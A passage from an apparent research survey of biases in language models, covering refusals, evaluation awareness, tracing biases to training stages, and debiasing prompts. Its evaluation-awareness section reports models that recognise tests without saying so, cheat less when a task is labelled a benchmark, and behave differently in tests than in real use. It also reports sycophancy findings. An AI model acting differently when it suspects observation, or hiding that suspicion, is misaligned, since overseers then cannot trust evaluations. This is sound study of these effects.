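gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points. Without a persona, it refused 14.4% of the time in the textbook version and 23.8% when the instructions named the experiment. With invented groups assigned by coin flip, naming the experiment had the opposite effect and lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. With either persona, the rate was never above 4.4%.

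Differences this large can distort a comparison of favouritism. Suppose the model gives its own group an extra 22% of the points whenever it answers, with or without a persona. If a refusal counts as favouring neither group, a refusal rate of 23.8% without the persona lowers the average to about 17%, while a rate of 2.5% with it lowers the average to about 21%. The persona would appear to increase favouritism, although it only reduced refusals. Leaving out the refusals avoids this error, but the model may have refused in the cases where it would have shown the most favouritism.

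The researchers nearly missed the refusals. Their program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model used a curly one, so the program classified the refusals as unreadable answers. Someone should always read a sample of the answers that a program can't classify.

### How often models suspect a test

A model can also pick up signs that it is being tested without recognising the particular experiment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to read the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the best classifier for each model could pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but this result doesn't show that the difference affects their answers.

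Models rarely say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's rates were 72% and 11%. Counting remarks about testing in a model's visible text therefore gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns.

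Anthropic has looked for awareness of being tested in the internal activity of its recent models. It found that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

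Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice tested this on a single task over a couple of days and calls the result tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht et al. in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual.

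A model's belief about the purpose of a test may affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, while a false purpose shifted it in the other. This fits PsyAgentBench, where the experiment's name also reveals what the researcher is measuring. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, so a suspicious model does not always behave better.

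These figures come mostly from safety tests, and the rates may be different for bias experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles*, which examines simulations of groups of people, reports that newer models recognised the underlying experiment more often. When two prompts are compared, the model may also suspect an experiment in only one of them. For example, a question about the weight of a pelican looks ordinary on its own, but not when the prompt also mentions a number from a slot machine.

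### A procedure for checking recognition

1. **Ask the model to identify the experiment.** Show it the exact prompt in a new conversation, ask whether it resembles a known study, and ask what result that study would predict. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used a stricter version, in which a model saw only a paper's reference and main claim and had to give the published effect size. The researchers flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published figure. Neither version shows whether the model used this knowledge during the task, so recognition is a reason for further tests and not for discarding the result.

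2. **Write new items with the same structure.** Rewording a famous item helps only if the model has memorised its exact words. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that detecting knowledge spread across many texts takes genuinely new material. Hagendorff and colleagues note that tasks generated by a program are less prone to contamination. The researcher should write several new scenarios and check that the control version is about as hard as the original.

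3. **Remove the psychological vocabulary.** Words such as "participant", "bias" and "experiment" can identify the task. An anchoring question can appear as part of a budget request, for example. The researcher should also run a version that names the experiment and one that gives it a wrong name.

4. **Compare all the versions.** This means running textbook and new items with no name, the right name and the wrong name, using the same settings and enough wordings for each.

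5. **Record refusals and signs of suspicion.** Refusal rates belong beside the bias scores for every version. To score suspicion, a researcher can adapt the scale in *Value Leakage* (2026), which counts even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test".

The pattern of results then limits what the researcher can conclude:

| Where the effect appears | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
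|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, on textbook and new items | A standing tendency on tasks like these | The model may recognise the structure of the task |
| Unnamed, on textbook items only | Recall | The new items may be harder or easier |
| Only when named, on textbook items | Recall triggered by the name | As above |
| Only when named, on textbook and new items | Acting out | The model may treat the name as an instruction |
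| On new items only | An effect that knowledge of the answer prevents | The treatment may provide useful information |
| Nowhere | No effect large enough to detect on these items | The items may be too easy, or suspicion may hide the effect |

If refusal rates differ between the versions, the researcher should check how much the result changes under different assumptions about the missing answers before using the table. If the conclusion depends on those assumptions, the difference in refusal rates is the only firm finding.

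## Tracing a bias to a stage of training

A chatbot's answers can't show where a framing effect came from, even when the effect appears in new scenarios that don't resemble any famous experiment. The model may have learned it from the pretraining text, from the example answers in its instruction data, or from raters' preferences. It may also result from chance variation in one training run, or from the prompt, including any hidden instructions that the company adds before the user's text.

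To separate these explanations, researchers need models or prompts that differ in only one respect.

| Possible source | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Chance in training | Repeat the same training with different random seeds |
| Pretraining | Give different pretrained models the same later training |
| Instruction data | Give one pretrained model different instruction data |
| Preference training | Test saved copies of one model before and after that stage |
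| The prompt | Ask the same model the same question in different formats |

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) made the first three comparisons with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each pretrained model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave them 12 models. They scored every model on 32 biases: the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

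Changing only the random seed used in tuning could change a model's measured bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, the three versions of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias. The three versions of T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring one's own group. A researcher who trained only one version could have reported a strong bias or none, depending on the seed. Averages over the three seeds were more reliable, and correlated with the scores of the developers' own tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

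The table shows these averages for four of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first three scores depend mostly on the pretrained model, while loss aversion depends mostly on the instruction data. But with 32 biases, a few would fit either pattern by chance, so Itzhak and colleagues also compared the models on all the biases at once. They wrote each model's scores as a list, the bias vector, and measured the distances between the lists. They then grouped the models by pretrained model or by instruction data and checked which grouping put similar models together. One measure of this is the silhouette score, which for each model is

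$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the other models in its group and $b$ is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average of $s$ is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if the grouping means nothing.

| Grouping | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |
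| Same instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Same pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |

Only the grouping by pretrained model did significantly better than shuffled labels. Models that shared a pretrained model were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models that shared instruction data. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but its grouping score of 0.104 is still weak. With separate scores for each scenario, the grouping by instruction data was also significant (0.034, against 0.066 for pretraining), so the instruction data had a small effect too.

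The experiment also used only two models, both small and old. To save money, the researchers used low-rank tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. This lighter tuning might preserve more of the pretrained model's behaviour. They partly addressed this by testing six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral released by other groups. The silhouette score was 0.096 when these models were grouped by pretraining and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data.

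OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the starting model, not only its training text. The main experiment didn't include preference training, so it can't show how much that stage matters.

### Following stereotypes through pretraining

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to find when social biases appear. Each test item was a pair of sentences, such as one calling people in Italy lazy and one calling them diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

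In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.

To check whether the text was responsible, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly it linked the words in each sentence. They used pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

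Suppose one word appears in 1% of passages and another in 10%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1% of passages. If they actually appear together in 0.3%, the PMI is ln 3, or about 1.1. From step 2,000 of pretraining onwards, models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words had a higher PMI in the text. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if the models learned stereotypes from words that occur together.

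Developers may know that a bias comes from the training text without knowing which text to remove. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on two benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the same benchmarks. Chance also affects bias scores. Across ten random seeds of another small model, the overall score on one benchmark varied by only 3.94 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

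Yahia and colleagues' test measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and predicting text is what pretraining teaches. An assistant could keep that preference and still learn to treat people equally when it makes a decision, so the evidence is not enough to support their conclusion that developers need to intervene during pretraining to reduce bias effectively.

### Reward models inherit values

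Preference training can pass on what a model learned in pretraining, because developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave to every possible one-token answer.

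The Llama-based models gave relatively higher rewards to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher rewards to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the answer probabilities of pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any post-training.

Christian and colleagues also compared the language models as if one were the result of training the other with rewards. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised version of RLHF, the reward that would turn one model into another depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Very rare tokens can have enormous ratios, so the researchers weighted the result by the average probability:

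$$\frac{p + q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

Here $p$ is a token's probability in the first model and $q$ its probability in the second. A token that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44. A token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a far larger ratio but scores almost zero. In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models tested.

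The ten reward models had different training histories, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of responses, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. Training on about 100,000 pairs largely removed it, though a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both. Two reward models from another team, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed after more than 630,000 pairs.

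Preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't an error by any of the four normative standards, but the experiment is relevant because it shows that a tendency that enters through preference training can originate in pretraining. Christian and colleagues add that when Murthy and colleagues followed value trade-offs through RLHF, they found a similar pattern, in which gaps between base models narrowed but did not close.

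### Evidence for post-training

Other studies seem to suggest the opposite. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions and mostly found stronger biases after tuning. The table shows two of the study's scores before and after tuning.

| Bias | GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral to Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
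| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

All of these increases were significant except T5's on the certainty effect. But the researchers scored the pretrained models by comparing the probabilities of preset answers and the tuned models by reading the text they generated, so part of the difference could come from the change in scoring method. A pretrained model may also score near zero because it can't follow the task. When the prompt included a few unrelated example questions, pretrained Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples.

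*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) attributes geopolitical bias to post-training. Bladon and Bent gave seven pairs of pretrained and chat models short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft. The models chose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, less justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied the order of the countries and kept the 31 of 79 scenarios where the answer usually switched between the two questions, as it should if a model prefers one country.

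Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. The pretrained model was close to neutral, with odds of about 0.9 to 1 in China's favour, while the chat model's odds were about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect, towards China if the developer was Chinese and away from it if the developer was Western. But a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

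The result also depended on the form of the answer. When Qwen explained its reasoning first, its odds in China's favour fell to about 2.3 to 1, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the pretrained models may have had preferences that a multiple-choice question didn't reveal. Pretrained Mistral, for example, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its neutral score is weak evidence that it had no preference. They also couldn't tell which part of post-training caused the shifts, because the developers didn't release enough information.

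Tracing a bias to a stage of training requires checkpoints from each stage, which the OLMo developers release. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used them to trace a bias towards harmless options. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

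A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without developing the bias. Its preference data contrasted strong reasoning with weak reasoning, while the Instruct data ranked chat responses. The preference data is therefore a more likely cause than DPO itself, although swapping only that data would be a cleaner test. The algorithm can also matter, as *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) found that different preference algorithms gave models different values even with the same data.

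### When the prompt hides the bias

Comparing a model before and after post-training is difficult because a pretrained model may not respond properly in a chat. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show how much this can affect the comparison. They asked models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong, and measured how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

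*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reported that pretrained models almost never follow such cues. In the later experiments, four of six pretrained models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. In that format, post-training seemed to increase cue-following in four models. When Gupta and colleagues gave the questions to both the pretrained and post-trained versions as plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

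Changing the prompt could reproduce part of the effect of training. On questions where a tuned model followed the misleading cue, pretrained Llama 3.1 8B followed it 22% of the time, but 69% of the time when the prompt began with eight ordinary turns of dialogue. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue, made it follow the cue in chat format at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples.

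The last stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, increased the influence of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons across two families of models. This bias seems to originate in pretraining, emerge in chats with a little instruction tuning, and grow stronger with reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the findings may not apply to other biases.

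### How the results fit together

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Suppose two pretrained models have framing scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and instruction tuning adds 0.3 to each, raising them to 0.4 and 0.6. The whole difference between the tuned models comes from pretraining, but tuning produced at least half of each model's score. A clustering test would therefore correctly detect the effect of pretraining, while a comparison before and after tuning would correctly detect the effect of tuning.

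Belief bias in the 2025 experiment follows much the same pattern. On valid arguments, pretrained OLMo and T5 scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03). After their developers tuned them, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the tuning datasets, OLMo's average stayed negative and T5's stayed positive. Tuning made the bias visible, but the starting model determined its direction. The researchers explain this with a "latent bias" that pretraining leaves in the model and tuning brings out. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't measure the latent bias directly.

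Later training can also hide a tendency, as when a chatbot rejects a stereotype that still affects its word associations. Different biases may come from different stages. Stereotypes about groups are common in ordinary text, so a model has many chances to learn them in pretraining. A preference for saying "no" to moral questions is more likely to come from chatbot training, since Cheung and colleagues found it in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in the pretrained version.

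### What an outsider can conclude

Most people can use a commercial model only through its API, the interface through which programs send prompts and receive answers. They can establish that the finished model has a bias and test how much the bias depends on their prompt, but they can't repeat the training with another random seed, swap the training data or test the model before post-training.

Comparing successive versions of a commercial model isn't enough to trace a bias to a stage of training, because several things may have changed between versions. Itzhak and colleagues found stronger biases in a version of GPT-3.5 trained with RLHF than in an earlier version without it, but they could not establish that RLHF was the cause, because OpenAI had not disclosed enough about the training.

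Another option is to compare many models statistically. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave 35 models seven psychology experiments and calculated ten measures of behaviour, such as how much risk a model took when inflating a virtual balloon that might burst. They then used a multilevel regression to predict some of these measures from features such as size, use of RLHF and whether the model was open. This type of regression allows for the fact that versions of the same base model resemble each other.

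On average, the behaviour of models with RLHF was 11.7% closer to people's. Open models took fewer risks than proprietary ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. Such results can suggest a cause but not isolate it, because models with RLHF differ from the others in many ways. For example, the chat versions of Llama 2 had received conversational training as well as RLHF. Proprietary models may also have hidden prompts that change their behaviour, and their developers often don't disclose the features that the regression needs. Of the 35 models, 24 were Llama 2 or versions of it, which limited the sample's variety.

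Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API. An outsider could fine-tune the model on several datasets, with several seeds, to learn how further training changes a bias. But every version would start from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment couldn't show which earlier stage the bias came from.

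## Reducing bias by changing the prompt or the procedure

People who cannot control how a model is trained can still change their prompts and how they use the answers. Many of the methods they have tried come from efforts to reduce bias in people.

| Remedy | Why it might work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A person who knows about a bias can try to correct for it | "Don't let the first number influence your estimate." |
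| Considering the opposite | Looking for contrary reasons brings up neglected evidence | "First give the best reasons why the figure could be much lower." |
| Questioning the answer | The model can criticise an answer once it has written it | "Could you be wrong?" |
| Rewriting the prompt | The model removes the biasing cue before it answers | "Rewrite this question without anything that could bias the answer." |
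| Changing the format | A different layout makes the right comparison easier | "Work out the arithmetic in writing, then answer." |
| Withholding information | A decision can't depend on something the model never receives | An application without the name or pronouns |

Rewriting the prompt or withholding information removes the biasing cue, while warnings, contrary reasons and follow-up questions leave it in place and depend on the model to correct for it.

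### Warnings and rewritten prompts

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared warnings with rewriting in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*. They gave models two-choice questions about finance, medicine and law, with a cue favouring the wrong answer. They told the models that 70% of the questions had that answer, that most people chose it, or that wrongly choosing the other answer would be severely punished. Another version combined several cues.

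In self-help, a method from Echterhoff and colleagues' 2024 BiasBuster framework, the model rewrites the prompt once and then answers the new version. Lyu and colleagues developed a stepwise method in which the model checks each sentence for bias, identifies the kind of bias, rewrites the prompt, and repeats these steps if any bias remains. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 medical questions per condition.

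| Method | "70% have this answer" | "Most people choose this" | Threat of punishment | Several cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 62% | 63% | 4% | 0% |
| Warning | 69% | 90% | 14% | 0% |
| Examples of biased and unbiased answers | 42% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Rewriting once | 90% | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Rewriting in steps | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |

The warning worked well against the influence of the majority's opinion but failed completely when several cues appeared together. Showing the model examples made its answers worse, perhaps because the examples added so much text to the prompt.

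Rewriting worked best here, but it needs a capable model. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the legal questions once, its average accuracy fell from 55.8% to 48.3%. The stepwise method raised its accuracy to 84.6%, with most of the gain in the first round.

These results probably overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the cue always pointed to the wrong answer. A model that chose the opposite of what the cue suggested would have scored 100%. Every question in the main comparison contained a cue, so the comparison can't show whether rewriting worsens answers to ordinary prompts.

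Some of the cues would be useful if they were true. If 70% of the answers really are B, a model should give B some extra weight, and deleting that fact would create base-rate neglect. It can also be sensible to avoid an answer that carries a severe penalty. Anyone who rewrites a prompt should therefore compare it with the original to check that no relevant facts are missing.

### Considering the opposite

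Psychologists have had some success asking people why their first judgement might be wrong. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people answered factual questions, considered how they might be mistaken, and then answered again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did when people simply guessed again. In a related technique, the pre-mortem, people imagine that a decision has turned out badly and explain why.

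Hills, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, tried a short version of this on GPT-4o. In one conversation, Hills started with a prompt adapted from the Word Association Test, and GPT-4o assigned all seven family words to Sara and all seven career words to John, which gives the maximum bias score of 1. Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?" The model replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

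In another conversation, GPT-4o answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that researchers had invented for a medical test. After the follow-up question, it said that the disorder appeared to be fictional. In a third conversation, it described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily when they have more options. It mentioned the controversy over the evidence only after the follow-up. A meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero.

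Hills ran each conversation more than ten times, with similar results. The admission of bias came after the first word list, so anyone who used that list would have received the full stereotype. Hills did not ask for a second list and score it.

All three examples also began with a flawed or incomplete answer. A model might respond "Yes, I could be wrong" just as readily after a correct answer, especially if it treats the question as a sign that the user disagrees. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If the follow-up leads it to correct 15 of its 30 mistakes but also to abandon 14 of its 70 correct answers, its score rises only to 71. A proper test would ask for a revised answer every time and count both the mistakes corrected and the correct answers abandoned.

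The question is still useful to a reader who wants to know what an answer left out. It may also work better if the model has to consider objections before it answers, although Hills did not test that. Asking for several estimates at once is not a reliable substitute, because in Jhang's experiments it increased some errors and reduced others.

### Changing the format

Changing the format works best when the researcher knows what causes the error. Writing out the arithmetic nearly eliminated the models' mistakes on Jhang's base-rate problems, for example, because they had all the numbers they needed and only had to combine them correctly.

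More general changes have had smaller effects. *The Bias is in the Details* reports that more specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%, while using larger models reduced it by up to 39.5%. Kraishan's instruction to restate every number lowered the anchoring score by an average of 0.015. The average score was 0.163, so even if the effect is real, the instruction removed only about a tenth of the bias. Two of the seven models did not improve.

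### Withholding information

People find it hard to judge as if they didn't know something, which is why hindsight bias persists even when they try to avoid it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models have the same difficulty. Unlike researchers who study people, they could remove the information and see what the model would have decided without it.

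They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, and described the person as male or female and as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. That made 520 prompts. A further 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they". The measure was

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

and the error was the distance between the model's answer to a full prompt and its answer to the version without race and gender. The table gives the average error for GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B.

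| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, with no instruction about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from its blind decision, and asking it to imagine not knowing the information moved them furthest. Giving the model a redacted copy didn't help either while the original was still in the conversation.

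The instructions reduced the average differences between groups but did not eliminate them. A model can treat groups more equally while becoming too generous or too strict with everyone. Qwen became more likely to say "yes" under all three instructions.

In some scenarios the bias reversed. GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men for a scholarship, by 0.67 on the same scale. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

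The errors don't measure how many decisions changed. A shift of 1.34 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, but a 99% chance only to 99.7%. Some of the error may come from the wording of the instructions rather than a failure to ignore information. Adding the same instructions to the redacted prompts would test this.

Christian and Mazor then let the models send a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves that saw only that prompt. The models rarely used the copy when told not to discriminate. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. The models also made mistakes in redacting the prompts. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of these prompts, and Qwen left them in 78%.

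The researchers therefore gave the models the answer from a properly redacted prompt. Both models usually followed it, their errors fell below the level seen with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group. In practice, it would be simpler to have a person or a program redact the application and to use the blind answer as the decision, so that the model cannot override it.

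The same approach reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. In 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagreed about cleaning, both models favoured whichever side was the user's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person. When the models could see a judgement made without knowing which side was the user's, GPT-4.1 followed that judgement in 83% of cases where it favoured the user and 76% of cases where it did not.

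Christian and Mazor interpret this difference as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the models were more likely to accept a judgement they already leaned towards.

Withholding information about a person's group has limits too. Even without a name, a CV can reveal the group through a school, a club or a gap in employment. Withholding is also the wrong remedy when the information is relevant, as sex is to some medical decisions.

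### Letting the model reason first

If biased answers come from quick associations, reasoning before answering might correct them. Apsel and Jones tested this with Bai and colleagues' Word Association Test. They chose 15 stereotypes for which the original study had found consistent bias: five about race, three about gender, two about religion and five about health. They tested each stereotype 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without it on each of four model families, for a total of 6,000 responses.

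Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have a setting that turns reasoning on or off. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers added an instruction to reason step by step. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with o3, a separate reasoning model. The table gives the average bias scores.

| Family | Without reasoning (95% interval) | With reasoning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 (0.364–0.462) | 0.130 (0.089–0.170) |
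| Claude | 0.589 (0.540–0.637) | 0.181 (0.138–0.224) |
| Gemini | 0.519 (0.464–0.573) | 0.491 (0.445–0.536) |
| Llama | 0.462 (0.414–0.510) | 0.461 (0.413–0.509) |
| All four | 0.488 (0.463–0.514) | 0.299 (0.276–0.322) |

The average score fell by more than two thirds for GPT and Claude but barely changed for Gemini and Llama. The Claude result is stronger evidence than the GPT result, because GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in other ways besides reasoning.

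Across the four families, reasoning significantly reduced bias on 10 of the 15 stereotypes. It reduced associations between race and guilt the most, followed by those between gender and career. Associations with skin tone and body weight hardly changed. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because words such as "dark" and "thin" have many ordinary uses, which makes the stereotype less obvious.

One possible explanation is that reasoning weakens all the associations a model learned from text. To test this, the researchers used words that people rate as neutral but that tend to appear in good or bad contexts. For example, "restore" often appears with "peace", and "cause" with "damage". The models paired words from good contexts with pleasant words and words from bad contexts with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency in any model family, and the scores for GPT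 and Claude rose slightly.

Reasoning may reduce bias by letting the model apply what it learned in post-training about avoiding stereotypes, since it probably does not weaken associations in general. This would explain why the effect was largest for well-known stereotypes, and differences in post-training could explain why it varied between companies. However, the evidence is indirect. The non-social test used only eight target words, and nobody had trained the models to avoid linking "cause" with unpleasant things, so there was no reason to expect reasoning to correct that association.

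Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning text either, so they could not tell whether reasoning prevented the stereotyped answer from forming or replaced it before the model replied. A model might also recognise a bias test and divide the words evenly, as Claude's frequent mentions of bias in Lee and Lai's experiment suggest.

### When longer reasoning comes with more bias

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) found that models tended to show more position bias on multiple-choice questions they reasoned about for longer. This held in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and exam tested, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.41. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its outputs.

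Difficult questions could cause both long reasoning and position bias, so the researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model continue. In R1-Qwen-7B, a small model, the continuations shifted towards a favoured position 16% of the time after early cuts and 32% after late ones. This is better evidence that reasoning itself adds bias. But question difficulty could still be a factor, because late cuts are only possible in long reasoning, which is more common on hard questions.

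The full-sized DeepSeek-R1 had an overall position-bias score of only 0.019, but it scored 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. A reasoning model can therefore be less biased than other models on average and still be most biased on the questions it reasons about longest. This helps reconcile the result with Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning models had little position bias on exams and performed more evenly when the answer could be in any of several documents.

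Small models may not benefit, even on average, from explaining their reasoning before choosing. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to do this, estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and also increased in two others. In Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model switched to favouring the opposite position.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) suggests why reasoning can both remove and create bias. It tracked the probability of "yes" in matched pairs of prompts and found that reasoning made the model more confident in whichever answer it was moving towards. For example, the probability might start at 55% for one applicant and 45% for another. If reasoning raises both to 95%, the gap disappears, but if it raises one to 95% and lowers the other to 5%, the gap grows from 10 to 90 percentage points.

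Reasoning length alone is a weak predictor of whether an answer is biased. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), longer reasoning was associated with more wrong answers on tests of social bias, but the correlations were between −0.15 and −0.23, so length accounted for about 5% of the variation at most. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that excessive deliberation in Qwen3 models predicted biased outputs even after controlling for length.

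*Value Leakage*, which studied how models' own values affect their estimates, found instead that longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models. But the models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was on the side of a threshold that conflicted with their values, so the bias may have affected the length of the reasoning rather than the reverse.

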